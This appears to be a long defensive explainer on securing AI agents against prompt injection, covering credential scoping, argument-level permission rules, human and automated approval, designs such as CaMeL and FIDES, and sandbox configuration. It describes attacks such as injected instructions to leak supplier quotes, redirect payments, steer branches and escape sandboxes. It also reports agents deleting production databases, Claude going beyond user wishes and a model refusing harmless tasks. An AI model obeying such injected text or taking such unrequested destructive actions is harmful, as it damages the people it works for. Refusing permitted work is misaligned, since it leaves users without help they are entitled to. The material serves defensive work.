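| Send email | No | No | Yes | Yes |
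| Edit supplier records | Yes | Possibly | No | Yes |

The headphone supplier sends an invitation whose description contains an instruction to find rival suppliers' quotes and email them to an outside address. If the agent has all five tools, nothing outside the model stops it from following the instruction.

The operator could remove the agent's access to private data. The agent would then receive only the supplier's name and research the company on the web, so it would hold no quotes for an attacker to steal. But the briefing would leave out last year's prices and the dispute about late deliveries, which the manager probably needs most.

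Without outsiders' text, the agent could read only messages and documents written by colleagues. This would exclude the invitation, but also the supplier's emails, which the meeting is about. Outsiders' text is also hard to remove completely, because a colleague's message may quote it and a document in the company's own folder may have come from an outsider.

For this job, it is probably best to remove the agent's ability to send data out. The agent can read the calendar and mail, and it saves its briefing as a file for the manager instead of sending it. The program that displays the file must not load images from the web, since EchoLeak sent data out that way. These limits rule out web research, but Meta describes a way to restore it. The agent does the research first, without access to private data. The harness then turns off outside communication for the rest of the session and opens the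 mailbox. An instruction from a hostile web page may still be in the context, but the agent can no longer send anything to the attacker. The order matters because an agent that read the mail first could leak its contents by putting them into a web address it requests.

Now suppose the operator blocks every way for the agent to send data out but leaves it the tool for editing supplier records. The trifecta is no longer complete, but the invitation can still contain an instruction to delete the rivals' records as duplicates. If the agent obeys, the company loses the records even though no data has leaked. The Rule of Two covers this case because the agent reads outsiders' text, has access to a sensitive system and can change it. The operator could prevent the deletion by making the records read-only during meeting preparation.

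Neither rule covers mistakes an agent makes without an attacker. One of Meta's examples that satisfies the Rule of Two is an internal coding agent that reads only trusted text but can change production systems. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had that kind of access. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't address mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

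### Narrower credentials

The agent should have its own account. If it uses a manager's login, the service can't distinguish its actions from hers, and revoking the agent's access would also lock her out. With a separate account, the operator can give the agent fewer permissions than the manager has and see in the logs what it did.

Each access token should have the narrowest scope the service permits, with separate permissions for reading and writing. The meeting agent needs to read mail but not delete it. Some services don't offer such a choice, and PocketOS's token for web domains allowed far more than its purpose required.

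A token can also be limited in time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the task and having a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. For the meeting agent, this could work as follows:

1. The manager starts the task, and the harness asks the credential service for read access to her mail.
2. The service keeps the long-lived login and issues a token that can only read mail and expires after 15 minutes.
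3. The harness attaches the token to the agent's calls, so the token never enters the model's context.
4. After 15 minutes, the mail system rejects the token, and the harness has to ask for another.

A short-lived token stolen from a log soon becomes useless. By contrast, the tokens taken from Salesloft still worked weeks after the intruders had lost access to its development platform. But short-lived tokens don't help if an intruder controls the credential service, and a hijacked agent can still do a lot of harm in 15 minutes if its token has a broad scope.

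Different agents need different limits. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a harness that applies a single policy to a whole task can't give two agents working on that task different authority. The agent that reads a supplier's website would have the same access as the one that reads the company's mail.

Limits on spending and on the number of actions reduce the damage when the other controls fail. If the payment service refuses to let the purchasing agent spend more than $2,000 a day, an attacker who takes complete control of the agent can steal no more than that each day. A limit on the number of actions is less useful when one action can do great harm, as when a single request deleted PocketOS's database and its backups. An attacker can also stay just below a limit for weeks, so somebody still has to read the records.

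### What MCP requires

A remote MCP server needs a way to identify callers and determine what they may do. The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, left this to each developer. The March 2025 revision added optional rules based on OAuth, the token standard that Drift's connections used.

The June 2025 revision addressed a more specific danger, that one server could use an agent's token to gain access to another. Suppose an agent connects to a malicious weather server and to the shop's document server. If the agent's token works for both, the weather server can use it to read the shop's files. The new rules require the agent's software to specify which server it wants a token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for another. A server also may not pass the token it receives on to a different service. A November 2025 revision made it easier to start with a narrow scope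 by letting a server request more access when a particular call needs it.

Older servers may lack any of these protections, as Dhamsania warned. Such a server might accept a token meant for another service, request every permission at the start, or use a fixed key, as about half of the servers in the Astrix survey did. These rules apply only to remote servers, since a local server normally takes its credentials from the settings on the user's machine. Even a server that follows every rule can't verify whether a call with a valid token reflects the user's wishes or an attacker's.

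### Rules on arguments

Permission to use a tool often covers both the action the user wants and the action an attacker wants. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user asks an agent to adjust her rent according to a letter from her landlord. To raise the rent, payment number 7, to 1,200, the agent needs the tool that changes scheduled payments. The letter also contains an injected instruction to use the same tool to redirect payment number 6, a music subscription, to the attacker. A harness that checks only the tool's name must allow both calls or block both.

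The harness therefore has to check the arguments too. If the meeting agent had to keep its email tool, its operator could add this rule:

```
when the agent calls send_email(recipients, body, attachments):
    if any recipient is not in the staff directory: block
    if the agent has already sent 5 emails today: block
    if there are attachments: ask the manager
    otherwise: allow

when the agent calls a tool that has no rule: block
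```

The rule uses the staff directory because outsiders can't edit it. The meeting's guest list would be a poor substitute, since the supplier wrote the invitation and could have put any address on it. The harness applies the rule the same way whatever the model has read, but it doesn't check the message body, so an injection could still make the agent send a colleague false information.

Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them. Progent works in four steps:

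1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules on tool names and arguments. It has seen no outside text at this stage.
2. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message and can try another way.
3. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose new rules. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's name on a messaging service, a new rule can limit its messages to that name.
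4. A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) is contained in A(P). Any widening needs approval.

This guarantees that the agent can't gain permissions without approval, even if an injection deceives the model that writes the rules. In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first set of rules alone cut it to 2.5%. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

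The guarantee wasn't responsible for these results, because in the main tests Shi and colleagues had the software approve every update that widened the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user. Only 6% of updates widened them. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every such update, no attack succeeded, but the reviewer had strong security awareness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that a hostile tool result could make Progent's update step loosen the rules. The solver detects this, but a person still has to refuse the change.

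Attack success rates also miss open permissions that no attack in the test uses. Sharma and colleagues therefore checked which of thousands of calls each defence would allow during AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, most of which calls the tasks didn't need. They gave more weight to calls that could do more harm, so wrongly allowing an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as allowing a harmless read. The results below are for defences that used Claude Sonnet 5 to write the rules or judge the calls.

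| Defence | Unneeded access left open, weighted by harm | Benchmark attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on tool names only | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not tested |
| AC4A, in which a model writes permissions once per task | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% and 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% and 87.6% |
| Permission Assistant, in which a model judges each call | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% and 74.2% |
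| Exact argument rules, written from the benchmark's own solutions | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | Not tested |

Rules on arguments clearly did better than rules on names. The differences in open access among AC4A, Progent and Permission Assistant are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in completed tasks are large. Progent did not reduce task completion in this test, while AC4A stopped the agent from finishing about a third of the tasks. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Progent's rules, completion fell to 82.5%, so Progent's result depends partly on the model that writes its rules.

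Even Progent's rules were often loose. In the rent task, they would have allowed a payment of 0.01 as well as the correct 1,200. The exact rules show that much tighter limits are possible in principle, but a real operator doesn't know the solution to each task in advance. The exact rules still blocked at least one necessary call in 21 of the 92 tasks that Sharma and colleagues could check.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a newer system that faced a harsher test on AgentDojo. The test inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as though the attacker had taken complete control of the model. The attack still succeeded in 18 of 609 cases (3%). Four of these attacks succeeded because the policy had no rule against a dangerous combination of tools, a weakness that one-by-one reviews also have.

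Companies may eventually get a shared way to apply such controls. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP says the standard extends its earlier guidance towards enforcement while an agent is running. The announcement doesn't describe the individual controls or say which products support them.

### What people notice when they approve actions

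Many of these systems rely on a person for decisions that rules can't cover. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions as the agent worked.

Users need to see what an action will do before they can decide well, so a prompt like "Allow send_email?" is of little use. A better prompt for the meeting agent would show the recipient's full address, state that it is outside the company, list the attached quotes and state that the agent can't recall the message. It would also show whether the address came from the manager's request or from an invitation. All of this should be visible without scrolling, unlike the attacker's number in the WhatsApp case. The prompt should also state how long the permission lasts. Wang and colleagues note that "always allow" quietly widens an agent's access, and that no product they surveyed has a systematic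 way to narrow it again.

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others, although they can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

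An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study, and in each session the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Fatigue made a difference, as the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But fatigue can't explain why even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing these prompts, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

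### Letting a model approve actions

The replacement is auto mode, in which a second model decides whether an action may go ahead. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. For most other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not web pages or other tool results, so instructions in them can't influence it directly. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

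Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review would have helped very little. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

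In most of those misses, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that people have to remain involved because a model can't know wishes that the user never stated. Their other argument, that none of the 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's intent, is weaker now because Anthropic announced four months later that Claude Code would do this by default. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

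Automated approval also helps against injection, but how much it helps depends on the agent's model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Against the three Claude models, 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's automated review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Auto mode leaves far more access open than Progent does. Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode would allow about 30% of unneeded access, weighted by harm, and 74 of 581 benchmark attacks. Their method places each call in the agent's instructions, which may affect whether auto mode allows it. Still, the result makes sense, because Anthropic designed auto mode to block destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions, so it can allow other actions that the task doesn't need. Auto mode can replace many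 approval prompts, but narrow permissions are still necessary.

### The case for broad access

An agent with broad access can handle steps in a task that its developer didn't anticipate. It also interrupts people less. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also says that users at business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although they may have been more active to begin with.

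Tight limits can also prevent useful work, and people tend to remove limits they find annoying. AC4A left the agent unable to finish many ordinary tasks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands.

These are good reasons for an agent to ask people fewer questions, but it can do so without having more access. A meeting agent that can read mail but can't send data out doesn't need approval for each search. A token that could only manage web domains would not have interrupted any of PocketOS's normal work. When nobody can predict what an agent will need, its operator can give it broad access to a test copy of the data instead of the live system. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that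 gave the agent write access to production during development work.

Limiting an agent's permissions takes effort, mostly in the setup. Someone has to choose the scopes, maintain the rules and find services that offer fine enough permissions, and a small company may have nobody to do it. The effort is probably worthwhile for an agent that can delete customer records, but hardly worthwhile for one that summarises public web pages.

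Narrow permissions also can't stop an attack that needs only actions the task allows. For example, text on the headphone supplier's website could lead the meeting agent to write in its briefing that the supplier's product is the best on the market, and the agent would make no forbidden call. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't prevent such attacks.

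## Can an agent be built so that outside text cannot choose its actions?

Narrow permissions reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do, but an attacker's text can still influence which of the permitted actions it takes. Some designers try to prevent this by building the harness so that outside text can't affect which tools run, whether or not the model recognises an attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

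### Fixing the plan first

The simplest approach is to have the model choose every tool call before it reads anything from outside. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The model sees only this request and plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John Doe. The harness runs those two calls and refuses any others.

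Suppose a stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The model may read the instruction while writing the email, but the plan has no step that opens the mailbox, and the recipient is already fixed. The stranger can still change what the email says, for example by adding a false meeting.

Other designs let outside text influence even less. A customer-service chatbot can choose from a short list of prepared actions, such as showing a link to the last order, and never receive the results. An agent that collects this month's invoices can give each file to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and answers only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause that copy to mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

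A fixed plan is harder to write when a later step needs a value from outside text. If the user wants to reply to an address mentioned in an email, the model doesn't have that address when it makes the plan.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes values between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process is as follows:

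1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`. The user sees the summary, but the privileged model has seen only the two variable names.

An instruction in the email to delete all messages reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, perhaps by adding a request that the user paste private data into a website. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model would remove the protection.

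Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. The privileged model can use a variable without seeing its value, which an attacker may have chosen.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a DeepMind system introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), addresses this weakness by checking the values as well as the plan. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks tool calls against a policy.

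Suppose the online shop's manager asks her assistant to "send the document Bob asked for to the address in his last email". The program might look like this:

```
email    = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
title    = quarantined_model("Which document does he ask for?", email)
address  = quarantined_model("Which address does he give?", email)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
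```

The privileged model writes all five lines without seeing the email. The interpreter then labels each value as it runs the program.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | Bob's message | The manager and Bob |
| `title` and `address` | Bob's message, through the quarantined model | The manager and Bob |
| `document` | The shop's files, selected by a title from Bob's message | Everyone with access to that file |

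Now suppose Bob's email quotes a message from an attacker with an instruction to use the attacker's address. The quarantined model may return that address. The program stays the same, so the attacker can't add a step that deletes files or sends a second email. But without a further check, the last line would send the document to the attacker.

The policy for `send_email` therefore has to check the recipient. In a similar example, Willison describes a rule that lets an email go out automatically only to a known, trusted address. For any other address, the interpreter can ask the user for approval.

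The policy should also check the attachment, because the attacker could change the document title instead of the address. If the quarantined model returns "payroll" and Bob isn't allowed to read the payroll file, a rule that files can be sent only to people allowed to read them would stop the email, even though Bob's address is trusted. But if the attacker picks another file that Bob is allowed to read, the email breaks no rule and Bob receives the wrong document.

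These checks also interrupt legitimate requests. Bob may have a new address, or the manager may want to share a file with him for the first time. In either case, she has to approve the email herself, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when asked.

CaMeL can also improve privacy. Reading an email is easier than writing the program, so the quarantined model can be a small one that runs on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model then never sees the email.

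### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels but chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and list who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is trusted only if all of them were, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol:

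{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Two basic policies use these labels. The first lets the agent take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The second lets it send information only to people who are allowed to read it. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable so that the main model's context stays trusted.

Sometimes the main model needs to know something about the hidden data. For example, a user may ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can have a quarantined model check for a request and restrict its answer to yes or no. The main model may see this answer because a yes or no can't contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker who wrote one of the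 emails can create a false calendar entry but can't make the agent call a different tool.

The labels don't cover what someone can infer from the agent's behaviour. Anyone who sees the new calendar entry can guess that an email asked for a meeting. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would stop the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading private data. They also assume that tool descriptions can be trusted, so FIDES doesn't protect against tool poisoning unless someone checks the descriptions first.

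### What the protection costs

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, after removing cases the benchmark had misjudged. When the model began by discarding tools it didn't need, the count fell to 20. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies turned off and none with them on.

An ordinary agent with the same policies also allowed no successful attacks, so the policies provided the security. FIDES's variables mainly help the agent stay useful under those policies, as shown by the share of tasks it completed when it was not under attack.

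| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policies are supposed to block many of the lost tasks. In banking, 44% of tasks require the agent to choose its next step from what it reads, for example by opening a file and following the instructions in it. FIDES's 52.5% is close to the 56% of banking tasks that don't require this. In travel, GPT-4o often failed to use the variables correctly, and replacing it with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised completion from 41% to 68%.

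The perfect security result was partly due to the test setup, because the researchers marked every field used in AgentDojo attacks as untrusted. A real company would have to work out for itself which fields outsiders can write to.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Other researchers' tests support this for security but not for usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With two of the three models tested in *Kairos* (2026), 0.2% and 0.4% of attacks against CaMeL succeeded, and it completed 38.0% and 40.4% of ordinary tasks. With the same two models, Progent, the system of generated permission rules, completed 78.2% and 82.1% of ordinary tasks but allowed 11.5% and 5.4% of attacks. Both papers propose rival defences, and their versions of CaMeL may not have worked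 as well as the original.

How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gave each agent in a group its own copy of CaMeL and measured how many ordinary tasks the group completed.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo, without and with CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% and 38.1% | 81.2% and 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% and 73.2% | 87.5% and 82.1% |
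| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% and 53.6% | 88.4% and 67.0% |

GPT-5.5 lost far less than GPT-4.1, and its loss on AssetOpsBench is small enough to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5 lost more than GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench, so a newer model doesn't guarantee a small loss. Claude Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo results are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks.

These designs also take more time and money to run. In FIDES, each question to the quarantined model adds a step. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the extra delay and expense and say they have not tried to reduce them.

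### Plans with many branches

When an agent operates a screen, what will appear there can't be known in advance. A website may show a cookie banner or a login prompt, or fail to load. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each anticipated situation. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

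An attacker can't add a branch to such a program but may be able to influence which branch runs. If an advertisement looks like a cookie banner, the agent may follow its cookie-banner branch, click the advertisement and arrive at the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They left out the data policies that CaMeL and FIDES use because a click at a given point on the screen could do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule for.

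Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that steering attacks worked 89.5% of the time against such a two-model agent, only slightly less often than against an ordinary agent (94.4%). Their system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent sees any web page. It checks the web requests and MCP calls that result from the agent's clicks, rather than the clicks themselves.

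COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in its own benchmark, which was built around COBRA's components. An attack counted as successful only if it broke the limits in force at that point, so the result shows that COBRA enforces its limits, but not that the limits are tight enough.

COBRA's protection depends on how detailed its limits are. In 14 attacks from WASP, a benchmark by other researchers, the injected action was on the same website the user had sent the agent to. For example, a user might ask for a comment on a project on GitLab, while the injection tries to add a key that gives access to the project's code. COBRA blocked none of these attacks when it knew only which websites were allowed, but it blocked all 14 when it also had a list of the operations each site offers. Someone has to supply that list and keep it up to date, and Zingrillo and colleagues are unsure whether website owners will.

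COBRA completed 140 of 361 computer tasks when Claude Sonnet 5 did both the planning and the screen reading, compared with 184 for an ordinary agent using the same model. COBRA's charges were about $0.63 per task. When GPT-5 did the planning and a small local model read the screen, the charges fell to about $0.33 per task and COBRA completed 133 tasks.

### What these designs leave open

Some tasks are too open-ended to plan in advance. The coding agent in the currency-conversion example has to read the ticket to find out what to build, and each failed test affects what it does next. A program could include more branches, but each one would be another action that outside text might select. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend building agents for specific jobs. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

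Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that CaMeL's users would have to specify and maintain its policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that he has trouble with such policies himself. A model can write some of the rules, but Wang and colleagues cite a system whose generated rules missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. They also found eight papers on labelling data as trusted or untrusted, but none of the 21 agent products in their survey used this method.

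A false value can also pass through a step that the user requested. If the shop asks for a program that fetches the exchange rate and updates its prices, the false rate of 15 yen to the dollar gets through, because a label records where a number came from, not whether it is correct.

A dishonest server can cause harm without changing the tool call. When Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 1,223 cases from *MCPTox*, it blocked the 1,210 attacks that changed the tool or its arguments. In the other 13, the agent made the call the user wanted and the server secretly did something else, as postmark-mcp did when it copied every email to its developer.

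### Would a well-trained model be enough?

A company might reasonably keep an ordinary agent and rely on a well-trained model with monitoring. Single attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time. CaMeL's attack success rates in *Kairos* were no lower, at 0.2% and 0.4%, although the tests used different attacks and models. CaMeL also failed to complete most of the ordinary tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark that measures how useful agents remain with defences in place, describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

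However, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their adaptive attacks, a low measured attack success rate may not hold for new attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for each defence. In everyday tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a fixed set of attacks succeeded against a ProtectAI filter 15.0% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the generated attacks. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, but the comparison shows how much a filter's score can depend on the attacks used to test it.

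With CaMeL, if the program has no step that deletes files, no wording in Bob's email can add one, including wording that nobody has tried. This assurance covers only the program's steps and the values that a policy checks, and it depends on correct labels and an interpreter without serious bugs.

| Situation | Well-trained model with monitoring | Program with labels and policies |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker finds a new wording | The attack may succeed | The attacker can't add a tool call |
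| An attacker changes an address | The model may notice | The policy blocks the call or asks the user, if someone wrote the right rule |
| A trusted source sends a false number | The model may notice if the number is implausible | The program uses it unless a rule checks its size |
| The next step depends on outside text | The agent can attempt the task | The agent can attempt it only if the program has a suitable branch |

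A company can also combine the two approaches, since a well-trained quarantined model is less likely to return the attacker's address. The fixed program is worth using for routine jobs such as sending documents or paying invoices, because the steps rarely change and a mistake can be expensive. The coding agent can't work this way, so its operator has to rely on training, monitoring and limits on what its commands can reach.

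## What does a sandbox contain, and what can still get out?

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, whatever the commands are. The operating system enforces these limits while a program runs and applies them to every other program it starts. By contrast, the harness applies a permission rule to the text of a command before running it, and the text may not show everything the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's test files contain.

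### Files, processes and network

A sandbox for a coding agent needs file, network and process boundaries. These determine which files a program can read or change, which addresses it can contact, and which other programs it can control or send requests to.

Each boundary is weak without the other two. Suppose a malicious package is running on a developer's laptop.

- If only its file access is limited, it can send out anything it can still read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives the example of SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other computers.
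- If only its network access is limited, it can add a command to a file that the developer's terminal runs at start-up. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that command runs outside the sandbox with a full internet connection.
- If both are limited but it can send requests to any program on the laptop, it can get one of them to act for it. Docker, which runs containers, has control over the whole machine. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands contact Docker effectively gives them that control too.

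*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports ways around the boundaries of four coding agents. Most of these methods only required the agent to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load.

### Four types of isolation

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network. A request to the kernel is called a system call. The main types of isolation differ in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's programs can reach.

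Under operating-system restrictions, a program runs on the host as usual, but the kernel blocks certain system calls. A container gives a group of programs their own view of files, processes and network, but the programs still use the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between a container and the real one and handles most system calls itself. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Small ones such as Firecracker leave out most of the simulated devices, so they start quickly and contain less code an attacker could exploit.

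The costs in the table come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

| Type | Shared with the host | What a flaw would expose | Cost in speed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel and any files the rules leave open | The host, if the flaw is in the kernel | Very low | Low |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the operator connects | The host and its other containers, if the flaw is in the kernel | Low | Medium |
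| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | Limited access to the real kernel, after a flaw in gVisor itself | None for pure calculation, about 2 times slower for simple system calls, up to 10–200 times slower for opening and closing many files | Medium |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | The host, if the flaw is in that software | High overall, although Firecracker starts in under 125 milliseconds | Medium to high |

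gVisor may slow a coding agent more than most programs, because installing packages and building software involve opening many small files. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that Cursor rejected virtual machines on the Mac because they started too slowly and used too much memory, and containers because they would run only Linux programs. Cursor chose Seatbelt, a set of operating-system restrictions that Apple deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses.

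A company that runs code for many customers has more reason to accept the drawbacks of stronger isolation, because one customer's code could attack the others. Anthropic uses operating-system restrictions for Claude Code on a developer's machine and gVisor for the Claude.ai website, according to Willison (2026).

For a single developer, a sandbox's settings probably matter more than its type. *Agentic AI and Security* describes container escapes as a low risk for mainstream uses, and most of the attacks in earlier sections needed no kernel flaw. They read files and contacted addresses that the user's account could already reach. A virtual machine that contains the developer's keys and has an open internet connection would not have stopped them.

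### A configuration for the shop's coding agent

The online shop's agent has to read tickets, edit one project, install packages and test the exchange-rate service. The following configuration allows these tasks and little else. It is written in plain words, but current coding agents and containers have settings for each part.

```
boundary: around the whole harness, including local MCP servers

files
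    read and write:  the project folder, a temporary folder
    read only:       system programs, the project's .git folder,
                     AGENTS.md, settings of the agent and the editor
    no access:       the project's .env file,
                     everything else in the home directory

processes
    run as an ordinary user, with at most 100 processes and 2 GB of memory
    apply the same limits to every program that a command starts
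    block requests to programs outside the sandbox, except the proxy

network
    no direct connections
    allow through the proxy:  the model's API
                              packages.shop.example
                              tracker.shop.example
                              api.rates.example
    refuse every other address without asking

credentials
    inside the sandbox: placeholders only
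    the proxy adds each real token, only on requests to its own service
```

The agent can't read the user's home directory, which holds personal files and often cloud keys and publishing tokens. It also can't read the project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords. The `.git` folder holds the project's history and can also hold hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. If the agent could write a hook, the developer's next commit might run it outside the sandbox. Making the whole folder read-only prevents this, but the developer then has to commit the agent's changes.

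AGENTS.md is read-only because of attacks like the one NVIDIA described, in which a malicious library wrote that file to give Codex instructions. The sandbox also has to stop programs from creating the file if it doesn't exist yet.

The proxy is a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved requests. It also keeps tokens away from the agent. When the agent tests the exchange-rate service, this works as follows:

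1. The test script finds a placeholder where it expects the token, and sends it with a request for today's rate.
2. The proxy checks that the address is on the list and decrypts the request.
3. It replaces the placeholder with the real token, encrypts the request again and forwards it to the exchange-rate company.

Docker and Claude Code both offer this method. Setup takes some work because programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificate before the proxy can decrypt their traffic. In Claude Code, if the proxy isn't set up to decrypt, the service receives the placeholder and rejects the request, so the test fails but the token isn't revealed.

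### What happens to a malicious package

Suppose a malicious package gets past the shop's checks and the agent installs it. The package searches for keys and tries to send them elsewhere and to remain on the laptop.

| What the package tries | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read cloud keys in the home directory | No access to the home directory | Blocked |
| Read tokens from the program's settings | Placeholders only | The package gets strings that don't work elsewhere |
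| Send what it found to the attacker's server | No direct connections, short address list | Blocked, and the proxy can log the attempt |
| Get Docker to read the keys | No requests to outside programs | Blocked |
| Add a Git hook that runs later | `.git` is read-only | Blocked |
| Post the shop's source code in a ticket | None, because the tracker is on the list | Allowed |
| Add a harmful line to the shop's own code | None, because the project is writable | Allowed |

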